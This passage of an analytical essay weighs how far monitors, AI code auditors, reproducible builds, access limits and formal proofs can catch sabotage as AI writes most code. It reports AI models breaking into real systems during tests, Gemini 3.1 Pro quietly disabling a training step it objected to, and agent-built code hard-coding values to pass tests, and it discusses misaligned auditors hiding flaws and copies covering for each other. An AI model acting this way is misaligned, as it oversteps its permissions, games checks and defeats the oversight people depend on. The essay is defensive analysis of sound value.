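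The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's argument still led to a rating of "very low", but that the company chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. This was sensible, because a company whose models do something it didn't expect has reason to doubt its whole method of estimating risk, even if it can't identify which step was wrong. But Anthropic doesn't attach probabilities to these ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much its estimate changed.

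A central premise of the August report is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and carry out misconduct without leaving signs that Anthropic would detect. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic's failure to find evidence of serious misconduct is reassuring only if models couldn't have hidden it.

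### What outside reviewers thought

METR reviewed the October 2025 pilot report. Bowman and colleagues say that METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers agreed with the report's assessment of the overall level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. For its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR could therefore check more of the argument than the public can, but readers have to take that part of its review on trust.

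METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) on the danger of AI automating AI research. The report also covered sabotage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. This wasn't a judgment on backdoors, but as AI does more of the research, fewer people may know the code well enough to notice one.

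Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz says it hadn't requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time. Anthropic separately planned to have METR review the summer's incidents.

#### Whether Anthropic would really notice

Mowshowitz welcomed how much the August report disclosed but rejected several of its arguments. Anthropic reasoned that a model planning serious harm would have to think about it so much that monitors would probably catch it at least once. Mowshowitz replied that the company hadn't noticed its models breaking into real systems until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. (Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and Mowshowitz mistakenly describes all of them as having unintended internet access.) Members of Congress similarly wrote, in a letter published by Representative Casar's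 office, that Anthropic had given no indication in its response that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic says it was already monitoring its internal coding agents, but that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. It has since added real-time monitoring to high-risk tests and extended its other monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents. This answer is reasonable for code, because the incidents didn't test the monitors on coding agents. But the incidents weaken the case that Mythos-class models lack the propensity for harm, since a closely related model had reasoned itself into attacking real systems. They also make it harder to assume that someone at the company will notice a problem that its formal checks miss.

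#### Hidden misalignment and unexpected threats

Anthropic thinks it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm even if a model had a serious, undetected misalignment that affected much of its behavior. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that if the company had overlooked such a widespread problem, it would be unlikely to have dealt with the consequences.

This objection is especially relevant to code because Claude models write most of Anthropic's code, review it and monitor the agents that write it. If the models shared an undetected aim, they might overlook each other's sabotage. In April, Anthropic judged this unlikely. Its researchers had spent tens of hours reading records that Claude models had scored, and had chosen many of those records without relying on the scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Small tests of whether Claude would cover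 for another copy of itself also found nothing worrying, though Anthropic conceded that the tests were probably not very realistic. People who can judge the code themselves are a valuable check because they don't share the models' aims.

Mowshowitz also doubts that ruling out a list of specific threats shows that a model is safe. The August report covers eight threats, after adding sabotage of other AI developers and of governments. Anthropic designed its safeguards with these threats in mind, so the safeguards may work less well against a threat it didn't think of. In April, the company claimed only that the threats on its list, and similar ones that the same safeguards address, accounted for the vast majority of the relevant risk.

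That is a fair criticism of the overall rating, but it matters less for backdoors, which Anthropic considered specifically. Mowshowitz's complaint that the company excludes honest mistakes is more relevant to maintainers. Debian's weak keys show that an honest mistake can do as much damage as a planted flaw, and a team that no longer understands its code may miss either.

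## AI systems as code auditors

Anthropic's automated reviewer reads each proposed change before it is merged. AI systems can also audit code that is already in use by searching a whole codebase for weaknesses. If they do this well enough, sabotage could become harder to get away with even as people read less code.

### Why detection might improve

Unprompted, human reviewers found some kinds of flaw only 3% or 21% of the time, so an AI auditor could miss many of these flaws and still find more than they did.

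An AI auditor can also reread every file after every change, including old code that nobody has opened in years, which no team of people would have time to do. People usually read a change once, when somebody proposes it, so a saboteur who gets past them may be safe for a long time. With regular AI audits, a planted flaw would also have to go unnoticed by better models developed after the saboteur wrote it.

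An AI auditor often doesn't need to know who wrote a flaw or why. A backdoor is only useful if somebody can exploit it, so a search for exploitable code may find it along with ordinary bugs. If the auditor can also demonstrate an attack, the maintainers have proof that the flaw is real even if they don't know the code well. Fixing ordinary bugs also makes a planted vulnerability harder to pass off as a mistake, because mistakes become rarer.

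### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, is the largest public trial of AI auditing so far. It gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software before similarly capable models became widely available. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first participants. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that about 150 more organizations joined later.

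By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the newer model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

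Anthropic didn't say how many of the partners' 10,000 vulnerabilities anyone had confirmed or fixed. It gave those figures only for its own separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Anthropic's open-source scan, as of May 22, 2026 | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed, mostly by six outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, at any severity | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
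| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows don't follow directly from the ones above, because the maintainers asked Anthropic to send some reports without assessing them first. For those reports, Anthropic relied on Claude's estimate of their severity.

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) saw "something fishy about the data" in this and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic explains that many of the reports were recent, it probably overlooked some patches, and maintainers were already overworked. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

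That explanation is plausible for the open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Companies fixing their own code were faster. Customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But Schneier is right that outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000 without more detail.

Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in software security had moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, reporting and patching them, work that people still mostly did. Glasswing therefore supports the claim that AI can find far more flaws than people had been finding, but it also shows how many of those flaws can remain in the software after they are found.

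### How much of the gain came from the model

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting a known one. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

The practical gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations published 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organizations may have searched harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

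The results for curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data, were similar. Several AI scanners had reportedly checked its code already, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this kind of work were fewer false alarms overall and more accurate assessments of which flaws were serious.

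This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was a breakthrough in finding flaws, but it hardly weakens the case for AI auditing. If older models were already good at it, maintainers can have several different models check the same code instead of depending on one company's restricted model. But the gain may have come mainly from spending, in which case projects with no money for audits would benefit much less.

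### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The flaws had existed for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

People had come close to finding one of them several times. Calif, the security firm that reported it, tells the history in *php2shell*. In 2004, Stefan Esser, who now works with the firm, found a related weakness in how PHP behaved when it reached its memory limit. In 2020, somebody reported a similar bug that seemed harmless.

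The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the flaw while fixing a problem found in a 2024 audit, PHP's first outside security audit in years. The security team suspected that an attacker might be able to use the flaw but found no practical way to do so. It worked out several possible repairs, but all had serious drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

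AI audits then showed how serious the problem was. Calif began one on July 30, 2026, with OpenAI's funding and its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Google's Wiz security team also found the flaws independently, using Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP credited all three organizations.

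OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif, which used only generally available models, was more cautious and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Its researchers had based their questions on Esser's earlier findings. By Calif's account, every major AI lab had already audited PHP extensively with AI, and the PHP Foundation had scanned it with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Yet the foundation made the flaw its top priority only after the August reports, so the earlier scan had evidently not shown how dangerous the flaw was.

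Calif has an interest in stressing its researchers' expertise, and OpenAI's report on the same day suggests that the flaw could be found without Calif's questions. But a project can pass several AI audits and still have a critical flaw. Such audits could also falsely reassure the maintainers of a codebase with a planted flaw.

The maintainers then took about ten weeks to release a fix after the first report. Few people knew PHP's core well enough to repair it, and the foundation's security staff eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. They also had to coordinate with companies that distribute PHP. News of the flaws leaked a day before the release. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack and that another company had released the fix early.

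*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November PHP patched seven critical vulnerabilities, one of them caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

The case is good evidence that AI can help people find serious flaws they have overlooked or underestimated, but it doesn't show that human understanding has become unnecessary. A developer saw the first signs of one flaw without having a working attack to demonstrate it, and the repair depended on the few people who knew that part of PHP.

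### From accidental flaws to planted ones

An auditor can recognize the PHP flaws without knowing what a website is for, because almost no software should let strangers run their own code on a server. Many backdoors break the same kind of general rule, and AI's success at finding accidental flaws is reasonable evidence that it would find those backdoors too.

Other sabotage breaks no general rule. In the simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a training run so that a step it objected to had no effect. This didn't give intruders a way in. To detect the change, an auditor would have had to know that the step was supposed to do something. If nobody on a team has recorded or remembers what its code is for, an auditor has little to compare the code with.

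Demonstrating an attack is also a less effective way to expose a backdoor that needs a secret. Only someone who knew the number matching Juniper's replaced constant could have proved that the constant was dangerous by decrypting traffic. An AI auditor might still have noticed that the constant had changed for no stated reason, but someone at Juniper would have had to find out whether there was a good reason.

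Planted flaws also differ from accidental ones because a saboteur can design them to get past an auditor, for example by choosing a kind of harm that current AI tools are likely to miss. An auditor's success rate on ordinary bugs will therefore tend to overstate its success rate on sabotage. Later audits may catch some of the sabotage that earlier ones missed, since a saboteur can't know exactly what future models will detect.

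The published figures don't give a detection rate even for accidental flaws. In Anthropic's open-source scan, 90.6% of the assessed warnings were real, but nobody knows what share of the real flaws the model found. For sabotage, that share matters more than the accuracy of the warnings, because a single overlooked backdoor may be enough for an attacker. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults themselves, but only for the kinds of fault they think to plant.

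### Auditors that resemble the author

A second auditor adds a lot of protection only if it misses different flaws from the first. Suppose two auditors each miss 30% of planted flaws. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of the flaws get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, 30% do, the same as with one auditor.

Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case. If the model writes a flawed change because it misunderstands how a library works, a copy reviewing the change may misunderstand the library in the same way. This can happen without any intent to harm.

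Sabotage would be harder to detect if the auditor shared the aims of the AI that wrote the code. A misaligned auditor could accurately report thousands of accidental flaws and leave out the few that served those aims. Its record would look excellent because people would judge it on the flaws they knew about. Planting flaws as a test might not expose it, since it would have no reason to hide them. There is no public case of this, but the small tests Anthropic has run can't rule it out.

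Language models also tend to favor their own work when asked to judge quality, which is a reason not to let a coding agent decide whether its own repair is better than a maintainer's. This bias fits the idea of shared blind spots, because a model that can't tell what its work lacks while writing it may not be able to tell when judging it. However, choosing the better of two pieces of work is different from searching code for a security flaw, and a model could overrate its code and still notice such a flaw in it. The bias also doesn't show that a model would favor a different model's code, and it isn't evidence of collusion, since a model could prefer its own work simply because it has poor judgment.

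Maintainers can make an audit more independent by using a model from another developer. It is less likely to share an unwanted aim that arose in one company's training. But models trained on similar material may still have the same gaps in knowledge, and when researchers recreated the AISI exercise, models from other developers behaved much like Mythos 5. Maintainers can also withhold the explanation given by the code's author from the auditor at first, because a misleading explanation could influence the auditor, as one would have influenced Anthropic's monitor in the PyPI incident.

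Having different people use the same model may also help. Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so their findings were less independent than the list of organizations suggests. But if Calif is right about why it succeeded where others had not, its researchers made up for some of the model's limits by knowing what to ask. Someone who understands a codebase and suspects a particular part of it could do the same when searching for sabotage.

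### People still have to judge the findings

AI auditors produce many reports that don't lead to a fix. Of the 1,752 warnings assessed in Anthropic's scan, 165 were wrong, and another 493 described real flaws that were less serious than the model estimated. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to group and check reports, but the PHP Foundation says "a person makes every call".

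The share of false alarms may also rise as software gets safer, because fewer real flaws are left to find. Only one of Mythos Preview's five reports on curl was correct, compared with nine in ten in the open-source scan. Five reports are easy to check, but a team that received hundreds with the same share of errors might start dismissing them without much thought. Anthropic's staff have already dismissed some correct warnings about training environments.

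A demonstrated attack lets maintainers confirm that a flaw exists with much less knowledge of the code, because they can run the attack and see the result. Repairing the flaw properly takes more knowledge, and the PatchBench results suggest that AI does not yet reliably do this for them. If a team responds to a large number of reports by merging agents' patches unread, each patch also gives a misaligned agent another chance to sabotage the code.

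Judging whether a flaw was planted is harder still. Some of the 23,019 suspected flaws of all severities in Anthropic's scan could be backdoors, and an auditor's report on a backdoor might look the same as its report on an accidental flaw. Patching the backdoor would remove it even if nobody realized it was deliberate, but the person or model that planted it could go on contributing code.

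## Checks that do not depend on anyone reading the code

AI auditors read code, and people have to judge their reports. Other checks compare files, block certain actions or verify a mathematical proof, and they work the same way whether or not anyone understands the code. Someone still has to decide what to compare, block or prove.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading source code tells people about a program only if the program really came from that source. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a compiler he had altered to put a backdoor into Unix's login program and to carry the alteration over into later versions of itself. The source code of both programs looked clean. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people from untrusted code.

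*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that a bug made Thompson's compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Its users noticed and broke the mechanism while experimenting, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever realized what it was. As with XZ Utils, people noticed something because the attacker had made a mistake.

Criminals have attacked developers' tools too. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit version of Xcode, Apple's programming software. One security firm estimated that the counterfeit had added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps.

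### Wheeler's reply

David A. Wheeler developed a defense in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, building on an idea by Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, a compiler's makers have used it to compile its own source code, and someone wants to know whether the resulting program matches that source. To find out, they compile the source with a second, unrelated compiler, which produces a new compiler that has different machine code but should behave the same way. They then use the new compiler to compile the source again. If the original program matches its source, the result should be bit-for-bit identical to it.

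To pass this test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers. The defender can choose the second one after the attack, or even write it. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC. Another project later applied it to GNU Mes, a small compiler, using three Linux distributions and three versions of GCC, and got identical results each time. Wheeler thinks the agreement adds only limited confidence, because the systems had much in common.

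A compiler that passes Wheeler's test may still be harmful. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding data-collection code to the programs it compiled, and Wheeler says his method typically couldn't detect that. Passing only means that people can learn what a compiler does by reading its source. Wheeler's answer to Thompson therefore makes source code worth reading again, which is less useful for a codebase that nobody reads.

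### How much software can be rebuilt

Reproducible builds apply the same kind of comparison to ordinary programs. A rebuilt copy must match the original bit for bit if it is built from the same source code, in the same build environment and with the same instructions (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). A mismatch can be a sign of tampering, but more often the build has recorded the time or the name of a folder. Developers have to remove these harmless differences, because otherwise a mismatch caused by a real attack would be hard to spot among thousands of others.

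Debian has gone furthest in requiring reproducible builds. In May 2026, its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

| Software | Share rebuilt identically |
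|---|---|
| Debian's next release, on ordinary PCs (May 2026) | 97.2% |
| Debian's current stable release, on ordinary PCs (May 2026) | 95.6% |
| Security updates to that stable release | 82.7% |
| Packages for the Nix system (2024) | Up to 93% |
| Popular Python packages, with two rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
| Docker images that could be built at all | 2.7% |

Levsen supplied the first three figures, and the others come from studies summarized in the Reproducible Builds project's monthly reports for June, July and February 2026. The studies used different methods, so small differences between the figures mean little. The low figure for security updates is based on only 15 source packages, but it still matters because users tend to install such updates quickly.

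The Python figures make the situation look worse than it is. When the researchers ignored differences they considered harmless, they matched 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source. But the check then depends on their judgment of what is harmless. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that Python packaging still has no defined way to do reproducible builds.

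Rebuilding also gets harder with time. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app catalog F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They succeeded with 83%, and 94% of those rebuilds still matched the published apps, so the check still worked for about 78% of the versions. This matters for detecting sabotage because investigators may not suspect a release until years later.

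A rebuild protects users only if someone acts on the result. A tool demonstrated in June 2026 makes a Debian system refuse any package that independent rebuilders haven't confirmed. Levsen, who helps run Debian's rebuilding service, wants more people to set up their own so that users don't have to put all their trust in him.

### Signed records of origin

Checking where a program came from often takes less work than rebuilding it. A provenance record lists the source code, tools and machine that produced a file. The builder signs it cryptographically so that others can detect any later change. If a tool turns out to have been compromised, people can use these records to find the software made with it. Cannon considers this a useful side effect of preparing for reproducible builds.

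A signature shows who vouched for a record, but a hijacked build server can sign a false one. One team described in the June report therefore argues that independent rebuilds protect better against tampering than provenance alone. Another paper in the same report points out that people may all reproduce the same compromised build if they start from the same bad tool or file, and it proposes recording which files a build actually opens. Independent rebuilds work best when combined with these records.

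Neither shows whether the source code is safe. Wheeler quotes the developers of Qubes, an operating system designed for security, who warn that properly signed code could still contain a backdoor if a trusted developer was malicious, had been coerced or had a compromised laptop. Similarly, a signed record could show which coding agent wrote a change, but not what the agent was trying to do.

Records of origin are also incomplete if nobody can connect a release to its place in the project's history. The July report describes a tool for this, whose developers studied 2,984 Python packages. Version labels led to the right point in the history for about 85% of them. For the rest, auditors would have had to examine more than 10.3 million changes, which the tool cut to under 65,000 by comparing file contents. The tool also separates files that exist only in the release from files whose contents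 differ. An addition like the one in XZ's release archive would be in the first group, but someone would still have to distinguish it from the harmless extra files.

### Limits on what software may do

Another approach is to assume that some harmful code will get through, and to limit the damage it can do. An operating system can prevent a program from opening files, contacting other computers or running commands when it doesn't need to. If a photo viewer can't use the network, a backdoor in it can't send the photos to anyone. This works equally well against sabotage and honest mistakes, so nobody has to establish who wrote the flaw or why.

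In *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, Coffee (2004) drew on the compiler lecture to argue that organizations should treat important systems as untrustworthy and place independent limits on them. The Qubes developers follow this advice by building the less trusted parts of their own software in isolation, so that malicious source code can't affect the core of the system or the developers' computers, even if it carries a valid signature. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes a stricter version for AI agents, allowing an action only after a formal check has shown it to be safe.

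Teams can also write tests for fixed security rules, like Anthropic's tests that certain computers can't communicate. Such a rule stays in force however often agents rewrite the code, unless they can also edit the rule. People should therefore approve every change to the rules and limits. Even a team that can't keep up with its code can realistically do this, since the rules are much shorter.

The incidents of 2026 show that limits are useful but can fail. Unusual network traffic alerted AISI to its agents' behavior, but Mythos 5 reached PyPI from a test environment that people thought was cut off from the internet. A team therefore has to test whether its limits work, as well as testing its code.

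Software also needs some access to do its job. A login program must be able to let people in, and an encryption library has to handle keys, so a backdoor in either can do great harm without exceeding its permissions. Limits on access are more effective for software such as a compression library, which needs little besides the data it is given.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification can cover behavior that is harmful but permitted. Someone writes a proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, and a proof checker verifies each step. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025) compares ordinary tests to experiments, because a program that passes them could still fail on an untested input.

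People don't have to read or trust the proof if they trust the checker. The core checker in Lean, a widely used language for writing programs and proofs, is a few thousand lines long. According to slides from Lean (2026), developers have also written independent checkers in several languages, and disagreements between them reveal bugs that no single checker would catch. The independent checkers serve much the same purpose as Wheeler's second compiler.

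A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may omit something the program needs to do. For example, the specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof of this, even though the program is useless.

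The table shows what happens to the list 3, 1, 3 as the specification improves.

| The output must be in order and ... | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| (no other condition) | An empty list |
| have the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| contain the same values as the input, ignoring repeats | 1, 3 |
| contain each value exactly as often as the input does | None |

Only the last version requires the function to return the same items. It allows just one output for any list, so every program that meets it sorts correctly.

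The incomplete versions are hard to spot because everything in them is true, so a reader has to notice what is missing. Even the last version doesn't limit how long the program may take or forbid it to send a copy of the list elsewhere. This may not matter for a sorting function, but encryption software can leak a secret key through small differences in how long it takes to run. A proof can rule out such a leak if the specification requires constant timing.

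### The case that AI makes proof affordable

Few companies have used formal verification, because for most software it cost more than the bugs did. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code.

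Kleppmann expects AI to change this calculation. Language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. If AI can prove its code correct, he would no longer look at that code and would prefer it to handwritten code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls this approach "vericoding". A person writes the specification, and AI writes the program and the proof.

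Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI also makes proof more necessary. People can't review code as fast as AI writes it, and an adversary can study a fixed set of tests and plant a flaw that passes them. A specification defines correct behavior independently of the AI that wrote the program. He also wants the proof checker to be independent of the company that supplies the AI. De Moura has an obvious interest in Lean's success, but his point about tests is sound. He notes that a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks contained hard-coded values that passed its tests but wouldn't work more generally.

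The evidence that AI can write such proofs has improved quickly. In March 2025, JetBrains researchers got promising results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three verification languages, as Willison (2025) noted. By February 2026, a general-purpose Claude model had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests. The model also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original, at every compression level. The work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026).

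This is an impressive result about software that people really use, but the theorem has gaps like those in the sorting example. It covers only inputs smaller than 1 GiB, a condition that the model added to complete the proof. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, since it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. It also doesn't cover files compressed by another program, which could include files from an attacker. The tests cover some of these gaps, but without the certainty of a proof.

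De Moura acknowledges that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system and has an unusually clear published standard. In February, a faster version was still being written and proved equivalent to the first.

### Whether a specification is easier to understand

Kleppmann and de Moura both accept the usual reply to their arguments, which is that people would still have to understand the specification. Kleppmann writes that the challenge will move to knowing whether "the properties that were proved are actually the properties that you cared about". De Moura expects specification to become the main work of engineers.

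For some components, reading the specification instead of the code would clearly be less work. The zlib theorem is only three lines long. A specification also needs to change less often than the code, so people might have to read it only once even if agents rewrote the program a hundred times. De Moura suggests that people who find logical notation difficult could instead write a slow but simple program that is obviously correct, then have AI write a fast one and prove that the two behave identically.

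The burden is much larger for software without such a clear purpose. A payroll system has to follow tax law, employment contracts and the habits of an office, and much of this may exist only in people's heads. Naur thought that programmers could never fully write down this kind of knowledge. A team with a lot of intent debt would have to rediscover what its software is for before it could specify anything.

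Teams could also lose their understanding of the specification. Kleppmann imagines AI translating between formal and everyday language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) and *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) study how well AI does this translation. Kleppmann may be right about honest mistakes, but a misaligned model that wrote both the specification and its explanation could leave out the one condition that its code violates. A team that wants protection from sabotage should have people write or closely read the specification, at least the parts where a backdoor would do the most damage.

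### Which checks could have exposed the earlier incidents

Each of these checks would have failed against at least one of the flaws in XZ Utils, Debian's OpenSSL and Juniper's firewalls.

| Check | XZ Utils | Debian | Juniper's constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rebuild | Yes, if it started from the public repository | No | Only if a clean copy of the source existed elsewhere |
| Signed record of origin | Yes, if it had to account for every file in the release | No | Possibly, by revealing a change that no engineer had made |
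| Limits on access | Could have contained it | No | No |
| Test of a fixed rule | Only if it happened to trigger a symptom | Yes, by looking for repeated keys | Yes, by comparing the constant with an approved value |
| Formal proof | Unlikely | Yes, with the right specification | Yes, if the specification fixed the constant |

Checks on a program's origin would have worked best against the XZ Utils backdoor, because part of it was missing from the public repository. A proof that the library compressed data correctly could have held for the source code even while the backdoor ran inside the login program. Keeping the library out of that program would have contained the attack even if no one had discovered it.

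Those origin checks would not have caught Debian's mistake, because the faulty code was public, its author was known, and any rebuild would have reproduced it exactly. A fixed test could have caught it if someone had thought to generate 32,768 keys of one type and size, each in a new process, and look for duplicates. The weakened generator could produce only 32,767 different keys of that type and size, so at least two would have matched.

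A proof might have helped Debian's maintainer more directly. If the specification had required all data supplied by programs to affect the pool, the proof would have failed as soon as the maintainer removed the line that mixed that data in. The maintainer would have learned that the line mattered, which the experts on the mailing list hadn't noticed. A coding agent making the same repair would get the same warning, as long as it couldn't remove the warning by weakening the specification.

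Juniper's constant is harder to verify because no proof about the program can establish that nobody knows the secret number behind it. A specification could only require the approved constant, and the intruders, who reportedly altered code on a server that prepared new releases, might have changed the specification too. Juniper would have needed a copy of it that they couldn't reach. In 2008, four years before anyone replaced the constant, an attempt to prove that all output passed through the second generator would have failed and revealed the bug that kept that generator from running.
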